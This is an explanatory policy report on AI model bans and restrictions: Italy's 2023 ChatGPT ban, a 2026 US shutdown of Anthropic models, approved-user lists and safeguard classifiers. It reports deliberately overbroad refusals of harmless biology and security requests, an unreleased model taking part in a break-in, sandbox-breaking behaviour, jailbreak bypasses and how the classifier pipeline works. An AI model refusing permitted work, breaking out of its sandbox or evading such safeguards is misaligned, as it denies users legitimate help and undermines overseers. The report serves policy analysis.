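Bertomeu and colleagues used share prices to estimate what investors thought the ban would cost. They matched each Italian company with a European one of similar size and profitability in the same industry. They also compared industries where ChatGPT can do many of the tasks, such as information and professional services, with industries where it can do fewer. During the ban, shares in the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than the comparison implied. Shares in Expert.ai, an Italian software company that had just announced a product built on GPT, fell about 8% on the day the ban was announced.

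In the same study, young firms did 6.8% worse than old ones, and small firms did 7.1% worse than large ones. This fits the idea that small firms have fewer substitutes. But all of the firms were publicly listed, so even the small ones were much bigger than a local business such as a travel agency.

The 9% figure does not measure lost output, because a share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years. If a company is worth fifteen times its annual profit and the ban wipes out one month's profit, its value should fall by a little over half of one percent. A 9% fall corresponds to about sixteen months of profit, and losing a chatbot for four weeks could not plausibly have cost that much directly.

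Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable rebound in these shares in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Something else may have pulled the shares down, but they favour the explanation that investors expected lasting trouble. They suggest that the ban may have damaged confidence in the long-term prospects of AI-exposed firms in Italy. If they are right, the harm came through the investment channel, and the fear of future bans cost more than the ban itself.

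The second explanation is harder to rule out. The researchers found that the same firms had not reacted more strongly to a downgrade of Italy's credit outlook in August 2022, which was bad news about the country as a whole. However, their calculation gives more weight to companies with a higher market value, so an unrelated bad month at a few large firms could have changed the result.

Relative share prices also can't measure the total cost. If one company loses customers to another, its shares fall and its rival's rise, but the country may produce as much as before. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the Italian market as a whole. They suggest that the ban may have protected large, established companies from smaller rivals, which would make part of the 9% a transfer between firms. Share prices don't reflect losses to unlisted businesses, or to students and hobbyists who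 used ChatGPT for free.

The team's evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because it compares analysts covering the same company. Analysts publish profit forecasts, which investors use to decide what shares are worth. The sample contained 177 analysts covering 112 Italian firms, and about a third of the analysts were in Italy, judging by their office phone numbers. During the ban, those in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue any forecast for a company in a given month, relative to foreign analysts covering the same company. Bad news about the company cannot easily explain this, since both groups would have faced it.

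*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the journal version published two years later, concentrates on this subject, and its abstract does not mention the share-price result. The researchers used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy did use AI less during the ban. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing. Forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell a share widened, which makes trading more expensive.

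### Getting around the block

OpenAI blocked users by internet address, so anyone who appeared to be outside Italy could still get in. Italians could do this with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a computer in another country, or with Tor, a free network that hides where the user is. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a combination of other EU countries whose earlier figures together resembled Italy's. They found that Google searches about VPNs and the number of Tor users both rose significantly in Italy after the ban.

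The data do not show how many people got around the ban, because searching for a VPN is not the same as using one and the researchers had no daily figures on VPN use. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Banning Disruptive Technologies is Likely Unpopular and Ineffective*, analysed about 15,000 posts about the ban on the social network X. Most opinions were negative, and users helped each other find workarounds. People who post about a ban are probably angrier about it and better with computers than most, so the posts are stronger evidence that workarounds were easy to find than that many people used them.

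Employees were often less free to get around the ban than people at home. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. Bertomeu and colleagues make a similar point about listed companies with strict security rules, and add that a VPN can slow a connection. A self-employed programmer had an advantage over a large company in this respect, so the ban may have been hardest on the organisations most careful about following rules.

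Workarounds also complicate the estimates. If some Italian programmers kept using ChatGPT, the measured loss understates how much ChatGPT was worth to them. Bonabi and colleagues tried to address this by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had a VPN, and got similar results. But the jump in searches and Tor use came in the first days, so the check is not very reassuring. The measured loss is still the right figure for what the ban actually cost Italy, but it is too low for judging a ban that people cannot evade.

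The Italian authority wanted OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. People who logged in through a VPN reduced the economic loss, but only by defeating the ban, since they kept supplying that data. When Anthropic switched its models off for every customer in June 2026, using a VPN could not restore access.

Users could also switch to another chatbot, though sources disagree about how much choice Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard remained available during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues, however, give European release dates after the ban for both, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, and Bertomeu and colleagues give the same date for Bard. Italians therefore seem to have had no close substitute from Anthropic or Google.

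They still had GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types. To test whether programmers had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues split projects by whether Copilot fully supported their programming languages. Output fell by 5.2% in projects with full support and by 8.5% in the others. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and the researchers concluded that few people had switched, although Copilot may have helped a little.

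### What the June 2026 shutdown cost

Forrester judged that losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was unlikely to affect companies substantially. The models had come out three days earlier, and most companies had little to lose because they had not yet built either one into their products in any meaningful way. Business Standard reports that developers in India had only recently begun experimenting with them.

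Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government and said it had instantly lost the latest tool at the centre of its development work. It called the harm "immediate" and "irreparable", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). A company that is suing has good reason to describe its losses strongly, and the tool had been out for only three days, so it cannot have been central to Legion's work for long.

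Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, measured the effect on programmers. The study compared 297 people on GitHub who had used Fable 5 during the three days it was available with 8,908 who had used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua identified the groups by a line that Anthropic's programming tool can add to a piece of work, naming the model that helped. Hua then counted how many of their pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, became part of the program within seven days.

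The Fable 5 users quickly switched to other models, mostly Opus 4.8. In those three days, 82% of their pull requests in the study named Fable 5. During the 19-day suspension, fewer than 1% did, and about 75% named Opus 4.8. The share of pull requests accepted was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 than when they did not, and the data are consistent with anything from a 4.3-point benefit to a 1.4-point disadvantage. Their total output, including work done without AI, did not fall during the suspension. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it.

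After Fable 5 came back, the programmers named it in only 27% of their pull requests. This partly reflects a cap that Anthropic placed on subscribers' use of the model until 7 July, but the figure is little evidence that people had badly wanted it back. Hua thinks the likely explanation is that programmers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do.

These programmers clearly kept working during the 19 days without Fable 5, but they may still have lost something. Before the release, they already got about 93% of their pull requests accepted, so the share had little room to rise. In a sample that Hua checked, the person who opened the pull request also merged it 95% of the time, so acceptance mostly meant that the programmer considered the work finished. Someone who needed an extra evening to finish it with Opus 4.8 could look the same in the data. The programmers had also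 had only three days to get used to Fable 5, and a shutdown after a year might have affected them differently.

The study also has little bearing on security work, where Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were supposed to be most useful. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports on a protest letter in which security experts argued that the order deprived defenders of tools while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, filled the gap. If they were right, some software flaws stayed unpatched longer and an American company lost customers to a Chinese one. Both effects are plausible, but the letter did not measure them.

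### Dependence since 2023

The Italian figures cover a time when ChatGPT was four months old. People now rely on such systems for far more of their work. Some of the best evidence on the effects of losing access comes from outages, when a technical failure cuts off every user at once.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao's *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (2025) examines how ChatGPT outages affected trading volume, the number of shares that change hands. Volume fell significantly during outages, especially for companies that had just published news, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Investors were apparently using ChatGPT to interpret the news and traded less without it.

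Hedge funds also seem to depend on generative AI. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that hedge funds using it earned abnormal returns 3–5% a year higher than those that did not. They used outages to test whether AI was the cause. Other kinds of investment company saw no significant gain. These returns are a doubtful measure of economic loss, though, because one trader's extra profit is often another's loss.

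Outages last hours, but in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. They put tasks off, gave some up and accepted lower standards in their writing. One worked overtime or rearranged her schedule because finding materials took so much longer. Participants also reported understanding their work better and feeling that it was more their own.

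A study of ten volunteers, six of them students, cannot show what a ban would cost a country. The volunteers also knew they would get the models back on the fifth day, so they could easily postpone tasks. One student said she would not have joined if she'd had a coding assignment due that week, so the study may have missed the people who would lose the most without the models.

As AI use grows, losing access to all of it would cost the economy more, but users also have more good models to choose from. Italy's 2023 ban removed a chatbot that had few close substitutes, while people who lost Fable 5 in the June shutdown could use Opus 4.8 the same evening. Withdrawing one model may now cost fairly little, at least when it is new and a slightly weaker one remains. An order against every model above some level of ability would also remove the substitutes, and neither event measures the cost of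 that.

### The harm a restriction prevents

None of these studies measures the harm that a restriction prevents. The Italian research does not estimate how much personal data the ban protected or how much people valued that protection. Hua counted pull requests but did not measure cyberattacks. Knowing that a ban reduced programmers' output by 6%, or barely at all, is therefore not enough to judge whether the ban was worthwhile.

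Prevented harm would be difficult to measure. A researcher could compare the number of cyberattacks before, during and after the June suspension, but the suspension lasted only 19 days, victims may take months to notice a break-in, and few attackers disclose which model they used. Attackers can also switch models, as programmers did. A close substitute that limits the disruption to ordinary users may therefore also reduce the benefit of a shutdown, unless the substitute lacks the dangerous ability.

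## Approved users and conditions for release

An agency whose restriction shuts out too many people can restore access for some of them without repealing it, either by exempting named users or by lifting the limit in return for promises from the developer. The US Commerce Department did both within a few days in June 2026, while the White House was already arranging something similar for a rival company's model.

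### A list of trusted organisations

Two weeks after the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. His letter of 26 June allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Annex A of the letter named them. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to those institutions, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees.

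The list got round the problem that had forced the shutdown, because Anthropic could at least tell which organisation held an account. A Brazilian analyst on a work visa could now use Mythos 5 at a listed bank, and the bank did not have to sort its staff by passport. (A foreign contractor at the same bank was a harder case, because the exemption covered employees.)

The release did not help unlisted companies, even those with only American employees, because Anthropic still had no way to verify their employees' nationality. In practice, the limit on foreigners had therefore become a limit on organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the controls as still applying to every organisation the administration had not approved.

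Fable 5 stayed offline despite having the stronger safeguards. It was meant for the public, and officials can only list users they can name. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach people who should not have them. A list of approved users suits that concern well, but it is less useful against jailbreaks of a public model, which any subscriber might try, and it does not limit what an employee of a listed company does with the model. For a mass-market product, a list of 100 organisations also locks out nearly all harmless users.

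### Promises in return for release

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. According to a New York Times report in Deccan Herald, it had also committed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and tell the government about malicious activity.

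Anthropic published a longer list of commitments the same day. It described them as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so some may not have been conditions of release.

| Commitment | Where it appears | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Find and address security risks in the models | Lutnick's letter | Government testers, and outside researchers who attack Fable 5 |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards, including for future models | Lutnick's letter | The officials involved, who also judge how much work is enough |
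| Tell the government about malicious activity, significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | Both | Hardly anyone, unless the same incident comes to light another way |
| Give government partners early access to major new models and their safeguards | Anthropic's post | The partners who receive the access |
| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic's post | The agencies that receive them |
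| Work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry | Anthropic's post | Anyone, once a standard exists |

The public can check very little of this, though officials can check most of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the new filter, but the public learned its verdict from Anthropic. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a few days after Trump signed his executive order of 2 June, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. As a partial substitute, outside researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 to a programme Anthropic opened on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws. They can later retry a jailbreak they reported, but cannot see whether Anthropic told the government about it.

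It would also be hard to establish that Anthropic had broken its commitments. The company agreed to work "diligently" on protocols, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it had done so. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, or "should circumstances change", which could happen through no fault of the company. This reservation probably added little to his legal power, because the department could have sent another letter like the one of 12 June without it, but it made clear that officials were prepared to do so.

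### Italy's conditions for ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority set much more specific conditions in 2023. On 11 April, less than two weeks into the ban, it issued a public order explaining what OpenAI had to do before ChatGPT could return. The company had until the end of the month to make these changes:

- Publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its models, and show it to people in Italy before they signed up.
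- Let people object to the use of their data and ask for false information about themselves to be corrected or deleted, even if they had never used ChatGPT.
- Stop treating its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead.
- Ask users in Italy for their age when the service came back.

The authority gave OpenAI longer to meet the remaining conditions. The company had to run a public information campaign by 15 May, submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May and have the system working by 30 September. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, with these tasks still to do.

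Anyone with a browser could check that the notice, the objection form and the age question existed. It was much harder to check whether OpenAI had stopped using someone's data. The age question also did little to keep children out, because at first it relied on what people typed, and a twelve-year-old could lie.

OpenAI could tell what it had to finish and by when, whereas the reports of Anthropic's commitments mention no deadlines or end date. The difference is partly due to the danger involved, because publishing the details of a jailbreak could help an attacker, while publishing a privacy notice helps nobody invade privacy. That is a good reason to keep test results secret, but it does not explain why the government could not publish a date for reviewing the commitments or say what would count as breaking them.

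Meeting the Italian conditions did not end OpenAI's trouble either. The authority continued its investigation and fined the company €15 million in December 2024.

### Executive Order 14409

The Commerce Department dealt with Anthropic case by case, but the White House already had a more regular process in preparation. Trump's order of 2 June gave officials sixty days to design it. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), describes a voluntary arrangement with three parts:

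1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

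A draft that Trump declined to sign in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. Sacks, who had lobbied against the earlier draft, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports. He also said participants had agreed to apply the process only to models with a meaningful jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not to every new version.

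The 30 days run until the model's release to trusted partners, which news reports often confuse with its release to the public. If officials use all 30 days and the partners then have the model to themselves for 13 days, the public gets it 43 days after the developer handed it over. The order puts no limit on how long the partners' preview can last.

The order also contains a clause that officials have cited as a ban on licensing AI models, but it only establishes that the section on frontier models doesn't authorise a mandatory licence. A separate clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's power over exports, so the department could require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the order without breaching the text. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from a progressive think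 tank, calls the administration's conduct a "stark contradiction" of the order. The conduct certainly conflicts with the order's stated dislike of heavy regulation. Developers can't do much about that in court, because the order, including its 30-day limit, creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In late June, before the new process was ready, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6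 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, officials hoped a staged release would let intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

OpenAI began the preview on 26 June, the day Lutnick sent Anthropic the approved-user list. Descriptions of the government's role differ. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that officials knew who the customers were. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman's version is probably closer to the truth, since Axios' source also described the partners as government-approved.

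OpenAI accepted the limit as the quickest route to a broad release, but it wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It said the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not say what they were, according to Smillie (2026) in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the thirteen days made the model any safer. Altman supported government testing as long as the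 process was "understandable, fair and quick".

A White House official disputed that OpenAI had received permission. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios in *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies decide for themselves when and how widely to release a model. This seems legally correct, since no rule required OpenAI to ask. But any sensible company would have considered what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before the preview. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to consult the administration, because a source told Axios that the two had been working together on the release since before the action against Anthropic.

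### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework for carrying out the executive order at the start of August. On 4 August they went through it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered.

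Most of what is known comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to several sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. Closed-source here means that the developer does not release the weights. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so a developer cannot tell whether its model is covered without asking the government.

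There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking test secret, because a developer that knows the exact threshold can train a model to score just below it. The order accordingly classifies the test and the threshold, but not the rest of the framework, such as how long a review can last or who counts as a trusted partner. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but that remark included no reason for withholding them. De Mooy points out that the government has for decades published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware in export rules while keeping its own assessment methods secret.

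Two of the reported terms affect how much a review burdens a developer. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more realistic, but it weakens Sacks's argument that companies could comply without delay, since developers would have little work left to do on a nearly finished model during the review. Developers would also have to limit their own employees' access during the review, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. There is a safety case for these restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that earlier proposals for governing AI had often neglected what companies do with unreleased models, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had recently taken part in a break-in at another company. But a developer that uses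 its newest model to build the next one could lose up to a month of that work.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A list of approved users probably could not work for them, because nobody controls who uses a copy. The exclusion still leaves a large gap, because an attacker who cannot get approved to use an American model may be able to download a slightly weaker Chinese one. Nolan observes that the models Washington worries about most include open ones from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

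### Releases since August

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested earlier Anthropic models before release, did not get it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The June order had named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Lutnick had lifted it two months earlier.

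Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

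There is some logic to securing one's own networks first, but keeping the British institute out removed one of the testers most likely to catch the kind of problem that had alarmed officials in June. The institute had found a substantial jailbreak of Fable 5 before that model's launch. The phrase "every new frontier model" also sounds broader than the narrow set of major advances that Sacks had described, though the official was talking about access for foreign governments, not the whole review.

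OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an easier release. Some cybersecurity customers got it on 3 September, with other paying customers to follow, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The British institute tested it before release. Staged access had by now become normal for the most capable models, though outsiders can't easily tell how much of this comes from officials and how much from the companies. OpenAI had its own reasons for caution after the summer's security breach.

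By November access had widened again. Since the release of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for the model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This is a clear improvement on Annex A for small hospitals, which can now apply. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that business customers can also use the model, even if they have not passed the cybersecurity check, through a product that limits its use to scanning code for flaws. The British institute tested the new model before its release.

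### Speed and the choice of users

The administration defends its approach mainly by arguing that it is fast and protects security. When Lutnick approved the list, Commerce spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that the department had worked "in just two weeks" to keep America ahead in AI while safeguarding its security. After the controls were lifted, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles said the shared priority was getting the best technology deployed "as quickly and safely as possible".

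The department lifted the restrictions fairly quickly. The listed organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 14 days, and everyone else regained access to Fable 5 after 19. By comparison, Italy took four weeks to get ChatGPT back, and a formal regulation with public comment would usually take many months. The department deserves less credit for this speed because its own order caused the shutdown. Neither Kass nor Wiles addressed the complaint that officials were choosing the users without explaining how.

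Officials published no eligibility criteria for the June list. A source told Reuters that it included many Fortune 500 companies, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). An organisation missing from the list could not tell whether officials had judged it unsafe or never considered it. It also had no published way to appeal, and Lutnick could change the list "at any time". De Mooy wants a written explanation for each decision and an appeal to a different government authority. Without these, De Mooy argues, researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never have enough influence to negotiate access.

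Secret criteria also make political favouritism hard to rule out. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the administration grants the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democratic National Committee. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. People with very different politics share the worry. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute said that government involvement in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Democratic Senator Mark Warner said he would watch for attempts to use the partnerships to make companies change their products or terms of service (the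 subject of Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon).

The treatment of Anthropic gives mixed evidence on whether politics influences approvals. An administration determined to ruin the company probably would not have given its models back within three weeks. But officials could still favour some users in less dramatic ways, and without published criteria, outsiders could not tell a political choice from a sound one.

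### Advantages for large companies

A list of approved users can help big companies even if nobody intends it to. Officials in a hurry will think first of organisations they already know, which are often large companies with staff in Washington. A bank that gets a bug-finding model two weeks early can repair its software before its smaller rivals know where to look. Executive Order 14409 directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools, including frontier models where appropriate. If officials carry that out, it would partly correct the bias, because these organisations may have no security team of their own.

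Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports a complaint from a coalition of groups on the left and right that large developers have read the framework, while companies outside the meetings have to guess what it says. Large developers also have more resources to take part in reviews. Anthropic promised the government dedicated research teams, computing power and engineers to work alongside its testers. A start-up with forty employees could not match that, and its review will be slower if a smooth review comes to depend on such help.

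Nolan reports that the exclusion of open models may help companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles, but that some people expect customers to prefer closed models with something like government approval. A cautious hospital, for example, might well choose a model that officials have examined over one they have not, even if the examination covered only hacking. It is too early to know which effect is larger.

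### Conditions that last

Anthropic negotiated its commitments while its best models were offline and its competitors were still selling theirs. A company in that position will accept terms it would otherwise resist, particularly terms that impose little burden today and apply to products it has not built yet. The specific concern in June was one bypass, which Anthropic's new filter blocks in over 99% of cases. Even so, Anthropic is still committed to working with officials on protocols for future models, and Lutnick still has the right to reconsider.

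That is not necessarily bad, because later models will be more capable and early warning of jailbreaks is useful to a government whatever prompted the promise to provide it. Several of the commitments also extended work that Anthropic had been doing with officials for nearly two years, so pressure cannot explain all of them. But a private bargain has no obvious occasion for anyone to ask whether it is still needed. A regulation might come up for renewal, or a legislature might hold hearings on it, but only the two parties can reopen an exchange of letters, and Anthropic would have to raise the matter with the department that can shut down its products.

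The bargain also applies to only one company. Other developers can make different promises, or none, for equally capable models. Anthropic has asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, which would also make its competitors bear the same costs.

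## Blocking dangerous requests instead of withdrawing the model

The June order restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic could not check. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can read users' requests, so it can enforce limits on them. The Commerce Department in effect accepted such a limit, along with Anthropic's promises, when it let Fable 5 return with a new filter. A German engineer and her American colleague can now both use the model to fix a spreadsheet, and Anthropic tries to stop both from using it to write ransomware.

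### How the filter works

The filter is a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. According to Anthropic's support pages, it checks more than the user's latest message. A request to Fable goes through these steps:

1. The classifier reads the request along with everything else the model has in front of it, including files, search results and stored notes about the user.
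2. If the request looks dangerous, the classifier blocks it before Fable answers. Otherwise Fable starts to answer, and the classifier can still stop it partway through.
3. After a block, the user gets a notice, and by default the system sends the same request to a weaker model. Opus 4.8 takes cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 takes those about biology and chemistry.

Having a weaker model answer blocked requests makes the classifier's mistakes less harmful. If the classifier takes a pharmacist's question about overdoses for a poisoning plan, the pharmacist still gets an answer. For many tasks, people lose little by using the weaker model, as Hua found with the programmers who went back to Opus 4.8 in June.

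The fallback does not always help, though. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the model's September update, explains that Fable scored zero on some computer-use and business tasks because a safeguard intervened. People can also trigger a block with text they did not write. A paralegal who asks for a summary of a court file about a hacked hospital might set off the classifier because of an expert's report on page 90.

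### The safety margin

Many computer-security skills are useful to both attackers and defenders, so any line between the two uses will be wrong for some people. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories it trains its cybersecurity classifier to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
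| High-risk dual use | Writing code that exploits a flaw, testing a client's defences by breaking in, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, reading security logs, studying for a certificate | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

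The low-risk requests that Anthropic blocks make up much of the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Users lose some harmless uses of the model, but someone who gets past the classifier within this margin has not yet obtained dangerous help. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers had done this and were still far from obtaining such help.

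The more harmless requests safeguards block as a safety margin, the more ways people will find to get past them without obtaining anything dangerous. An official who hears only that someone got past the safeguards may mistake each of these cases for a serious failure.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5 shared Mythos 5's abilities, so a missed harmful request could do more damage than before. A narrower margin would also have required a more accurate classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. Even basic questions about cancer sent users to the weaker model, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026).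 A company spokesperson told the outlet it had been necessary to be "overly conservative".

The developer knowingly chose this overbroad restriction, and as a temporary measure it was probably better than withholding the model. A worried patient still got an answer, and people with no interest in biology could use Fable 5. Biologists had more reason to complain, because useful and dangerous research can begin the same way. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier has little basis for judging whether a user who requests help with that step wants to make a medicine or a poison.

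Anthropic's biology post uses "false positive" for a block on content outside the areas the classifier is supposed to guard. By that definition, blocking a tester whom a bank has hired to break into its network is not a false positive, because Anthropic means to block such work in Fable 5. Here, the term covers any block on a harmless request, including the tester's. Anthropic's figures may therefore understate how often it turns away legitimate users.

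### What a stricter filter costs

Suppose people send a model 10 million requests, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The company can use one of two filters or withdraw the model.

| Choice | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that catches 99% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones | 990 | 10 | 99,990 |
| Filter that catches 99.9% of harmful requests and blocks 3% of harmless ones | 999 | 1 | 299,970 |
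| Withdrawing the model | 1,000 | 0 | 9,999,000 |

The looser filter stops about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one. It classifies 99% of each kind correctly, but harmless requests are so much more common that they make up nearly all of the requests it blocks. The stricter filter stops 9 more harmful requests and 199,980 more harmless ones, or 22,220 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. Withdrawing the model stops the last harmful request and another 9.7 million harmless ones.

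Whether the stricter filter is worthwhile depends on how much a block harms the user. If the weaker model's answer is nearly as good, a block might cause ten cents' worth of trouble. Stopping one more harmful request would then cause about $2,200 worth of trouble in total, which is very little if that request had even a small chance of helping someone shut down a power grid. The total is much higher if some of the blocked users are security staff trying to repair a hospital's network.

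Counting requests also understates the benefit of the stricter filter, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance falls to about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, though, and a hundred blocked requests from one account should attract attention. Anthropic monitors use across multiple requests to catch such patterns.

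Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, points out that this figure includes blocks on genuinely dangerous requests, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate. The average also hides large differences between users, since an accountant might never have seen a block while a biologist would have seen them constantly.

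The Hacker News reports that in one external test of the filter, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. That is encouraging, though a developer is most likely to have prepared for techniques that are already public.

There is much less outside evidence on false refusals, and no independent group seems to have published a rate for Fable 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter article, judged the filters "quite sensitive" based on examples spreading online. Such examples cannot give a rate, because people rarely post about requests that went through.

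Anthropic's own test scores offer a rough substitute. On the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. The safeguards may have lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five percentage points. Some of that gap could be due to chance, and Anthropic may have meant to block some of the tasks that were blocked.

### The June filter and later changes

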